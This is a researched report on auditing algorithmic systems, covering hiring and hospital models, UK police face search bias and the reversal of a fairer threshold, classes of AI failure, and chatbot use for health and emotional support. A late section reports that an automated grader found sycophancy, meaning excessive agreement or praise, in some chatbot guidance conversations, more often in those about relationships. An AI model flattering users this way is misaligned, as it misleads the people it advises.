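In hiring, human decisions may be less biased than algorithmic ones. Kline and colleagues found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, below the 10.6% that failed for Black applicants at pymetrics. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first comes from invented applicants of equal quality and the second from real applicants of unknown quality. Some of the companies in Kline's study may also have used algorithms.

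A shared algorithm can also reject the same person everywhere, which separate managers usually don't do. A vendor's mistake can affect an applicant at many employers, whereas a prejudiced manager affects only one. Among people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% received no recommendation at all, more than chance would produce. In Kline's data, by contrast, the number of applicants with no callbacks was about what Bommasani and colleagues expected if companies decided independently.

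The claim that algorithms are easier to inspect than human decision-makers holds up well when researchers have access to the algorithms. At researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for, a test no one could run with 495 hiring managers. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But the researchers estimated that people who applied within a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to be almost sure of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

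Repair is less certain. Researchers cut the hospital algorithm's bias by 84% in tests once they had found the cause and had a better label. Epic took four years to replace its model, and many customers kept the old one. Amsterdam's attempt at correction failed. A flawed algorithm may still be better than the people it replaces, but testing this requires comparing the two for each use, on the same cases and by the same measure of success. None of the four audits fully made this comparison.

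### Access, missing outcomes and unquestioned objectives

Auditors can examine only the systems and data that someone gives them access to. Hospitals that buy Epic's model can test it because they hold both the scores and the patients' records, while job applicants have neither kind of data. Pymetrics gave researchers its data voluntarily, under an agreement that ended in December 2025, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same. The systems that outsiders have audited are not a random sample, because vendors who expect bad results have more reason to refuse access, and journalists and researchers have more reason to pursue systems they already suspect.

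Access to one tool may not be enough for an audit either, because a fair tool can be part of an unfair process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, therefore follows candidates through several stages of recruitment. The pymetrics data did not include employers' final decisions, so nobody could tell whether recruiters widened or narrowed the gaps.

The decisions under study can also cause outcomes to be missing, as with the refused loan applicants described earlier. The bail study had data only on what released defendants did, so it compared strict judges with lenient ones who had received similar cases. Most audits cannot make such a comparison.

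A less obvious problem with the sepsis tests is that the clinical definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. If the model flags a case that staff miss, the audit records the correct warning as a false alarm. The audit may also record a false alarm as correct if the alert leads a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make the patient count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this second effect and found that the rate of recorded sepsis had not changed after the new model arrived, but every site had already been using alerts from the old one.

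Auditors can also accept a system's objective without asking whether it is the right one. An auditor who checked the hospital algorithm only against its own label would have approved it. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and who can contest the result. Asking these questions achieves little unless someone has the authority to act on the answers. In Amsterdam, an advisory council of welfare recipients objected to the project's purpose, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

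## A single case in detail: face search by UK police

The audits above show how a system's errors fall on different groups, but they reveal less about how the people in charge respond to such findings. There is evidence of both for face search by UK police. A national laboratory measured the bias, journalists saw internal documents about how police chiefs reacted, and inspectors later examined how officers used the results.

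### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The Police National Database combines intelligence from police forces across the UK. It includes about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Forces and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that usually comes from a security camera, a phone, a doorbell or social media. Software from Cognitec extracts features from the face, compares them with the custody photographs and scores each photograph for similarity. It then lists the highest-scoring photographs, called candidates.

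Two settings control this list: the maximum number of candidates and the threshold for appearing on it. Without a threshold, the software always returns its best matches, even if the person in the probe image has never been in custody and every candidate is therefore wrong. A higher threshold leaves more of these lists empty, but it can exclude the right person, especially if the picture is poor.

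A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who must review it again and look for other evidence. Under the official rules, a match is intelligence (a lead to follow up), not evidence. A false match can make someone in the database a suspect because they look like the person in the picture.

### What the laboratory measured

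The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software on photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The researchers searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. The set also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any candidate above the threshold was therefore a false positive.

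| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

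At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for White subjects. At 0.70, it was only about four times the rate for White subjects, but far more searches produced false positives. More than seven in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the set returned somebody else.

The exact ratio at 0.80 is unreliable. White volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the searches, so a rate of 0.04% corresponds to about one false match, and a second would have halved the ratio. But the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

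Averages also hide differences between subgroups. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but most of that difference came from Black women. The rate for White women was 0.1%, and Asian women had a lower rate than Asian men, though that difference was not statistically significant. The rate also varied by age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

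The gap in false positives shrinks as the threshold rises. At 0.85 it was too small to be statistically significant, and at 0.90 there were no false positives in any group. But at 0.90 the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects. At 0.85, it found Black and White subjects about equally often. For someone in the database, being missed is less harmful than being wrongly listed, although a victim of crime may disagree.

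Error rates in real searches may differ from those in the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test set, so the software has more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. The mix of people in it is different too. If it contains many more White men than Black women, as arrest figures suggest, White men have more potential look-alikes than they did in the test, and the gap between groups could be smaller in practice.

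The results also depend on whom police search for, because most candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who the wrong top candidates would be, at a threshold of 0.70, if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women would make up 9% of them but account for about 1% of arrests in the six groups. White men would make up 29% but account for 69% of arrests. If police searched for equal numbers of people from each group, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong top candidates. The mix of people police search for can therefore affect the outcome more than the software's bias does.

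### A higher threshold for a month

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes what followed, based on internal documents seen by The Guardian and the newsroom Liberty Investigates.

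Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision in October 2024. According to Jones, ministers first heard about the bias that same month.

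The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex, but also recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces had reason to value the searches, because a violent offender whom a search fails to identify may attack someone else. In a Home Office test, a 2021 update to the software produced seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men.

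Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and added that false matches waste police time.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show which side was right, because both figures count possible matches whether or not they were correct. In every 1,000 searches, 420 fewer would have returned anyone, and how much police lost depends on how many of those 420 had produced the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in every 100 searches for people who were in the set. On that evidence, most of the matches police lost would have been false. But real probe images are often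 worse than the volunteers' photographs, and correct matches from poor images may get lower scores, so the forces may have lost more genuine leads than the laboratory results suggest. They could have measured this by following up a sample of the lost matches.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office disclosed that, at the police setting, the software found the right person in more than 99% of the laboratory's searches for people who were in the set. The laboratory measured 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the police setting is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are significant.

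More recent figures are consistent with a low threshold. In the year to March 2026, UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches (searches made after an event), and 74% returned at least one possible match. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports these figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the police inspectorate. They may not cover quite the same searches as the 56% figure.

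### Publication

The Home Office published the test results on December 4, 2025, more than a year after the reversal. It said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances" and did not give the rates for each group in its summary. But it acknowledged that these circumstances occurred at the setting police used.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee local forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case. DIGIT reported that the association said this was "more by luck than design".

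In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" face search and to check images against the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

### How officers used the results

The Home Office's main defense was that trained people check every match. After publishing the results, it said that police had reissued their training and guidance. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to inspect how forces used the searches.

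The inspectorate published its findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that some users had uploaded blurred images or images with more than one face. The inspectors also found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and that some acted on possible matches without making enough other enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

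The laboratory's test shows why the choice of probe image matters. In some of its searches, a small face in the background of the picture caused a false match. The researchers noticed these odd results, marked the eyes by hand and ran the search again. An investigator who doesn't know who is in the picture is less likely to notice such a mistake. US police have also searched with unsuitable images.

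Checking a match by eye provides limited protection because the software has chosen the most similar faces out of millions, so an innocent candidate will often look like the suspect to a person too. Stronger confirmation has to come from evidence other than the face, such as where the candidate was at the time of the crime. An officer who skips this step because the computer found a match is showing automation bias, but one who was never told it was required may just lack training.

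The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which left the people in them open to false matches for longer than the rules allowed. CaraComp notes that police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

The data regulator had found related weaknesses a few months earlier in audits of five forces. Their compliance with data protection law was mixed, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was worse for searches of stored images than for live cameras.

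Critics and police responded differently to the inspection. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told The Guardian that it was "alarming" for officers to treat a match as evidence. Fussey pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny of AI systems. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs' council, said police remained committed to responsible use and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's possibilities. The published accounts refer only to "some" investigators, so readers can't tell whether these mistakes occur in one case in ten or one in a thousand.

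### Model, setting and use

The model, the threshold and the officers each contributed to the risk. Even before anyone sets a threshold, the software gives photos of different people higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. The laboratory measured this gap but did not investigate its cause, so the results don't show whether the training photographs were responsible. Using this model was also a choice. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database ran version 5.5, released in 2020, although Cognitec had since reached version 5.9.

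The threshold determines how many of these false matches reach an operator. Police chiefs changed it twice within about a month, while the model stayed the same. They knew of a setting that reduced the bias, so the bias that remained after October 2024 resulted partly from their decision.

Officers then determine whether a false match affects anyone. Their checks can reduce the number of people harmed without changing the ratio of errors between groups. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black people and 1,000 for White people, none of whom are in the database, and the software makes errors at the rates the laboratory found for a threshold of 0.75. It wrongly returns candidates in 237 of the searches for Black people and 24 of those for White people. If operators and investigators catch 90% of these errors in both groups, about 24 and 2 remain, and the ratio is still about ten to one.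 The Home Office's claim that manual checks protect the public from the bias is therefore only partly right, even if the checks work well, which the laboratory did not test.

The bias is harder to connect to particular arrests. By November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights raised the issue in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary. The committee cited a Guardian report that a face recognition error had led police to arrest an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away, and asked how the Home Office counted such cases.

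A wrongful arrest after a false match would not prove that the software's bias caused the arrest, because software with equal error rates would also produce some false matches, including some of people from minority groups. To detect the effect of the bias, researchers would need to know how many searches police had run for each group and how many of those had led officers to the wrong person. Forces that don't log their searches can't supply those numbers.

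This case also can't show how common such bias is in other face recognition systems. The same laboratory had earlier tested software from another company, NEC, that London and South Wales police use. Sims reported in *Security Matters* that the software had settings with no statistically significant differences between groups, and that the laboratory found no variation for retrospective searches. Even this comparison depends on which searches the laboratory counted, because the Cognitec software also performed almost equally well for every group when the right person was in the set and there was no threshold.

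Use varies between forces as well. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of searches produced no match or lead, whereas 74% of UK searches returned a possible match. The Scottish figure may include only matches that an operator accepted. If so, the difference suggests that results depend heavily on the operator.

### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

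The Home Office intends to replace the Cognitec software with an algorithm from the company Idemia, as part of a new national service. In December 2025 it expected to start using the new algorithm in 2026, but in March 2026 it was still preparing to test the algorithm with police. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an announcement from November 4, says forces can start adopting it in 2027. The Cognitec software therefore probably remains in general use.

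The announcement describes the new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias". In a March 2026 answer, also titled *Police*, Jones had said more carefully that it "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". The old software also showed no statistically significant bias in its false positives at thresholds of 0.85 and above, but police chose not to stay at a setting that reduced the bias. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noticed the minister's wording in an earlier letter and asked whether police would have to use the unbiased settings.

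Jones's answer to another question a few days later suggests that they would not. The Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. One chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The new algorithm may make this choice easier if it finds nearly as many people at a fair setting as at an unfair one. If it doesn't, forces could complain about lost leads again, as they did in 2024.

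The government also plans to legislate. Inspectors found that no comprehensive law governs the technology, which makes it harder for forces to understand what they are allowed to do. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific police powers and duties and a new independent oversight body. Police technologies would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and the new body could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules.

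By mid-November 2026 the government had not yet put the necessary Police Reform Bill before Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how national technical standards would emerge, whether the new body would have enough resources, and who would decide if a particular use of the technology was acceptable. A compulsory bias test would not prevent a repeat of 2024 unless the rules also covered the threshold that police choose afterwards.

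## Why systems end up outside their intended use

A system's intended use is the task, population and conditions its developers built and tested it for. UK police officers who searched with blurred photographs or treated a match as proof went beyond the intended use of face search. Collections of reported failures show more of the ways people misapply systems than this one case can, and data from chatbot companies show what people do with products that have no fixed purpose.

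### Four classes of failure

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) classified failures from a spreadsheet of more than 800 incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had described the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They tagged each case with what had gone wrong, then merged and regrouped the tags into four classes.

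| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data have no plausible link to the target, or the necessary data don't exist | Predicting from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out a safeguard | A smoke alarm that an accidental wave of the hand could silence |
| Failures after deployment | Conditions change, someone attacks the system, or people use it in unplanned ways | A search engine that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do |
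| Communication failures | Sellers make false claims, or sell a product for a purpose it can't reliably serve | A startup whose accounting "AI" was mostly human accountants |

Mismatched use can lead to a failure in any of these classes. Raji and colleagues classify police searches with poor photographs as failures after deployment, for instance, but a seller's misleading advice to police as a communication failure. The classes describe how the product failed but don't explain why someone chose it for the job.

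### Which failures better models remove

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" begins, "Deployed AI systems often do not work." It appeared in June 2022, before ChatGPT, and many of its cases involve systems far weaker than current ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, still cited it in 2025 as evidence that AI systems often "fail profoundly at even basic tasks". The paper is poor evidence of that about today's models. Its evidence was limited even in 2022, because it collects failures and leaves out the systems that worked.

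More capable models should remove some of these failures. The search engine's advice about seizures came from a language model that could not handle negation, which current models handle well. Failures caused by misspellings or small formatting changes have probably become rarer too.

Better models help less with bad engineering decisions. In 2011, Idaho began building a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The developers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of data entry errors and entries that made no sense, and they built the formula from the rest. A capable model might have detected the problems with the data, but the developers already knew about them.

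Making a model more capable barely helps when the task is impossible. If a face contains no information about future crimes, a better model still can't use it to predict them. Predictive policing, which tries to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, lacks the right data. Police records reflect which crimes victims report and where officers patrol, so a stronger model would only get better at predicting what police record, rather than what crimes occur.

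Communication failures depend on how far a seller's claims exceed what the product can do. Software can now do much more of an accountant's work than it could when the startup ScaleFactor made its claims, so the same claims would be less false today. But a seller can still recommend a capable product for a purpose nobody has tested. Unplanned uses may even become more common as models improve, because people try a capable system on tasks, such as answering questions about chest pain, that they would never give a loan-scoring program.

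### Reuse is cheaper than rebuilding

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a "portability trap", in which people apply a system designed for one social setting in another, where it misleads or does harm. The paper traces this partly to the culture of computer science, where programmers learn to value code they can reuse anywhere.

Machine learning makes this kind of reuse easy because it classifies problems by their form. Whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an applicant will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no predictions, so the same software can handle all three. But the form doesn't show how much harm each error does. An unsuitable applicant who passes a résumé screen makes some extra work for the employer, while a defendant whom a system wrongly flags may stay in jail. A balance between false positives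 and false negatives that suits one setting could be badly wrong in the other.

People also respond to systems differently in different places. A developer might promise a court that racial disparities will stay below a certain level if judges use the recommended thresholds, but disparities may exceed that level if judges follow the recommendations only sometimes. Selbst and colleagues argue that a tool may not transfer well even from one court to another. Statistical methods for adapting a model to new data can correct for some differences in the people it scores, but not for changes in how the institution uses the scores.

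Doctors have used Whisper, OpenAI's transcription tool, to transcribe consultations with patients. The AI Now Institute, citing a 2024 Associated Press investigation, reports that Whisper often invented whole passages during silences. Such errors are more serious in a medical record, where they could affect treatment, than in a podcast transcript.

Reuse is often sensible, since few hospitals could afford to build their own transcription software. It becomes a problem when none of the money saved goes toward testing the tool in its new setting.

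### Sellers' defaults and claims

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California tested Rekognition, the face recognition product Amazon was selling to police. The ACLU compared members of the US Congress with a database of arrest photographs, using the default threshold of 80%. As Raji and colleagues recount, the software falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of them people of color.

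Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%. But the company had used 80% or 85% in blog posts and other marketing, and its advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that customers did not read. At least one police client said it hadn't known it needed to change the default.

The ACLU's test showed how the product performed with the settings Amazon supplied, but Amazon had a point that it didn't show how the product would perform for a police force that followed the manual. Many customers never change a default, so whoever sets it in effect chooses the threshold for them. A setting of 80% might be reasonable for sorting holiday photographs, where a wrong match does little harm. Police who kept it were using a setting suited to a different task, possibly without knowing they could change it.

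A seller can also mislead buyers with a real test result. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese into English as accurately as people did. Outside researchers found this was not true when they judged whole documents or compared the system with expert translators. Translation software has improved greatly since then, but a test result can still mislead buyers of any product if the seller's test is easier than their own task.

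### Buyers who cannot test what they buy

A buyer could catch a misleading claim by testing the product, but many buyers lack the expertise or access to do so. One of the most serious cases Raji and colleagues describe involves the UK Home Office. In 2014, a BBC investigation found that some international students had paid or arranged for others to take their English exams. ETS, which provided the exams, then used voice recognition to look for such cheating.

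ETS classified 58% of 58,459 UK tests as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable", leaving about 3% that it did not consider suspicious. The UK's National Audit Office found that the Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results and did not at first ask an outside expert to do so. The Home Office still began canceling the visas of people whose tests ETS had classified as invalid.

Experts later estimated the error rate at 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 33,900 invalid results, about 340 to 10,200 of them were wrong. The number of successful appeals doesn't settle how many were wrong. Of 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won, but only a fraction of them by disproving the accusation of cheating.

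The Home Office could have noticed a problem without understanding voice recognition. When a system flags 97% of cases as suspicious, either there is reason to suspect almost everyone or the system is bad at separating honest people from cheats. Officials could also have estimated the false positive rate before anyone lost a visa by asking ETS to run the system on recordings from people known to have taken their own tests.

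Secrecy can prevent even these simple checks. When people in Idaho asked why their assistance had suddenly fallen, officials told the local ACLU that the formula was a trade secret, and disclosed it only when a class action lawsuit forced them to. The people who reviewed appeals didn't question the formula's results, because they considered that beyond their authority and expertise.

### Purposes that expand

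Even when a system has been properly tested for its first purpose, people may start using it for others. Many US courts use risk scores before trial to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear at a hearing or, less often, commit a crime while on release. Selbst and colleagues note that courts also use risk assessment tools at sentencing and parole hearings.

Reusing a pretrial risk score at sentencing is attractive because the court already has the score and can use it again at almost no cost. But a sentence may last for years, and it depends on what the person did as well as what they might do next. Someone who misses hearings because they have no transport could have a high pretrial score without being dangerous, so even a score that predicted missed hearings perfectly would be the wrong measure for sentencing.

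In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the COMPAS score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court also required written warnings, including that the developer had designed COMPAS to help the corrections department with decisions after sentencing, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. These warnings disclose the mismatch but don't make the score better suited to sentencing.

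### Unsuitable inputs

Sometimes people use a system for its intended purpose but give it the wrong inputs. Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" images in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, according to documents obtained by the news site Motherboard. Other US police departments have uploaded sketches and celebrity photographs.

An investigator usually can't take a better picture of a suspect, so the choice is often between searching with a poor picture and not searching at all, and a search takes little effort. Raji and colleagues argue that designers can prevent such misuse with instructions, warnings or error messages, and that a system without these does not function properly.

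Warnings may not be enough to prevent misuse. The Las Vegas records described the images as unsuitable, which suggests that someone, or the software, had detected the problem. A system that rejected such images would be harder to misuse, but it would also block the occasional search that might have found the right person.

### Chatbots have no single intended use

A face search tool or a risk score has an intended purpose, and people can use it for something else. But developers sell chatbots for almost any language task, and each user decides what to do with them. Usage data are therefore the best guide to what chatbots are for in practice.

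In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied use of the product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Over the period they compared, the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

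Surveys seem to show far more emotional use. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users in a survey of 2,000 UK adults had used chatbots for personal and emotional support. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a separate survey of 2,028 people. According to eWEEK's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), one in three had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, which is a broader category than the "therapy" in the article's title. Nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily.

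The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Chatterji and colleagues counted messages and the surveys counted people. Someone who sends 99 messages about work and one about a divorce has used the chatbot for emotional support, but that use makes up only 1% of their messages. The share of messages is a reasonable measure of what people mostly use the product for, but the share of people is more useful for judging how many could be affected if it handles a sensitive subject badly.

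Companies and pollsters have also measured how people use AI for health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) and Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which covers its chatbot Claude, use the companies' own records. KFF, a US health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March (KFF, 2026) and 2,480 in May (KFF, 2026).

| Group measured | Result |
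|---|---|
| All ChatGPT messages | More than 5% are about healthcare |
| ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users | One in four asks about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people do so each day |
| About 639,000 Claude conversations | About 6% seek personal guidance, of which 27% concern health and wellness |
| US adults, over the past year | 32% used AI for health advice (29% for physical health, 16% for mental health) |
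| US adults, at least monthly | 29% use AI for health information, up from 17% in June 2024 |

The figures for Claude mean that about 1.6% of the conversations sought personal guidance on health. This is lower than ChatGPT's share partly because Anthropic counted only people who asked what they should do and left out requests for facts. The two products also have different users.

In the March poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health advice said wanting a quick answer was a major reason. But 19% gave the cost of seeing a doctor or other provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a larger US survey by West Health and Gallup, in which 14% of recent users said they could not pay for a doctor's visit.

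Many users don't check the advice with a professional. In the March poll, 58% of those who asked about physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who asked about mental health did. Some of the others may not have needed to, for example if they only wanted a normal test result explained.

People can start using a chatbot for something sensitive without having planned to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support often arises by accident in conversations that began with a practical task. A tenant who asks for help with a letter to a landlord, for example, may end up discussing the fear of losing their home. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) points out that developers did not originally design general language models to provide this kind of support.

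A chatbot's reliability can also vary from one use to another. When Anthropic checked its guidance conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, an automated grader found it in 9% overall but in 25% of those about relationships. A company that looked only at the overall figure would underestimate sycophancy in conversations about relationships.

### A warning about health chatbots

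ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* explains that general chatbots are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for healthcare, yet patients and clinicians increasingly use them. ECRI says the chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

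In some operations, surgeons cut tissue with an electric current, which leaves the body through an electrode on the patient's skin. ECRI's experts asked a chatbot whether they could place this electrode over the shoulder blade. The chatbot said they could, but placing it there can cause burns.

This was a test question, so the answer injured nobody. ECRI chooses its hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, and ranks them by expert judgment rather than by a count of injured patients. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately tested general chatbots and excluded products built for health, such as ChatGPT Health. The warning is good evidence that general chatbots can give dangerous answers, but it doesn't show how often they do.

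ECRI acknowledges that chatbots can provide valuable help, but its word "misuse" implies that people who ask them medical questions are doing something the product isn't for. OpenAI describes much the same activity as a benefit and calls ChatGPT an "ally" in healthcare. Anthropic says that Claude is "not designed to provide medical guidance", but found people asking it about medication doses and infant care.

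### Intended purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider (usually the company that develops the system) specifies in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse need not be malicious, and could include an officer uploading a blurred photograph because no better one exists.

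The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must assess the risks of both a system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, and describe known risks in the instructions. Organizations that use a high-risk system must follow those instructions. An organization that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for it as a provider.

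The reference to sales materials limits a company's ability to blame its customers. Under a rule like this, Amazon would have struggled to argue that an 80% threshold was outside Rekognition's intended purpose, because its own marketing had used that setting.

The rules fit private use of chatbots less well. A general chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, so the duty to assess foreseeable misuse may not apply to it in this form. A person who asks about their own symptoms at home doesn't take on the provider's duties either, because the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. A company could state that its chatbot isn't for medical use while publishing stories about people who used it that way. It is unclear how much weight the statement would carry in that case. Tens of millions of people ask health questions every day, so no company could plausibly call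 this use unforeseeable.

Testing every possible use is harder. OpenAI argues that US regulators should not require data on how a consumer medical AI performs for every disease, because this would be neither feasible nor necessary. That seems right for rare diseases, but it doesn't justify leaving common uses untested, and developers can find those in their own usage data. Anthropic plans to create tests for high-stakes legal, parenting, health and financial questions, with a focus on people who have nobody else to ask.

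### The case for unplanned use

A chatbot that refused every question its developers had not planned for would be safer in some cases and useless in many others. OpenAI describes the case of Ayrin Santoso in San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost some of her vision. The family thought she was tired. ChatGPT warned that the cause could be a dangerous rise in blood pressure and possibly a stroke. A blood pressure reading supported the warning, and her mother went to hospital and has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye.

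Another argument for using chatbots for health advice is that some people have poor access to care. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Without a chatbot, some of the people sending them might realistically have only a web search or no advice at all, so a doctor is the wrong comparison. The trial by Bean and colleagues made a fairer comparison with people's usual sources and found no advantage for chatbots, though it tested only models from 2024.

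OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. This is weaker evidence of unmet need than it may appear, because 15 of every 24 hours fall outside that window and many of the questions may not have required a clinic.

Medicine has long allowed some unplanned use. In many countries, doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition or age group, or at a dose, that the regulator has not approved. This off-label use can help patients who have no approved treatment, and it can lead to new discoveries.

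OpenAI's report includes an example of how such a discovery begins. For about two decades, a patient with a rare food allergy had become severely ill from even traces of wheat. After starting the drug dupilumab for eczema, which is an approved use, they accidentally ate wheat and had no reaction. The symptoms returned when their insurance interrupted the treatment and went away when they resumed it. Their doctor's team then reported seven more patients whose food allergies had improved while taking the drug. Eight cases can't prove that the drug works for food allergies, but they give researchers a specific hypothesis to test.

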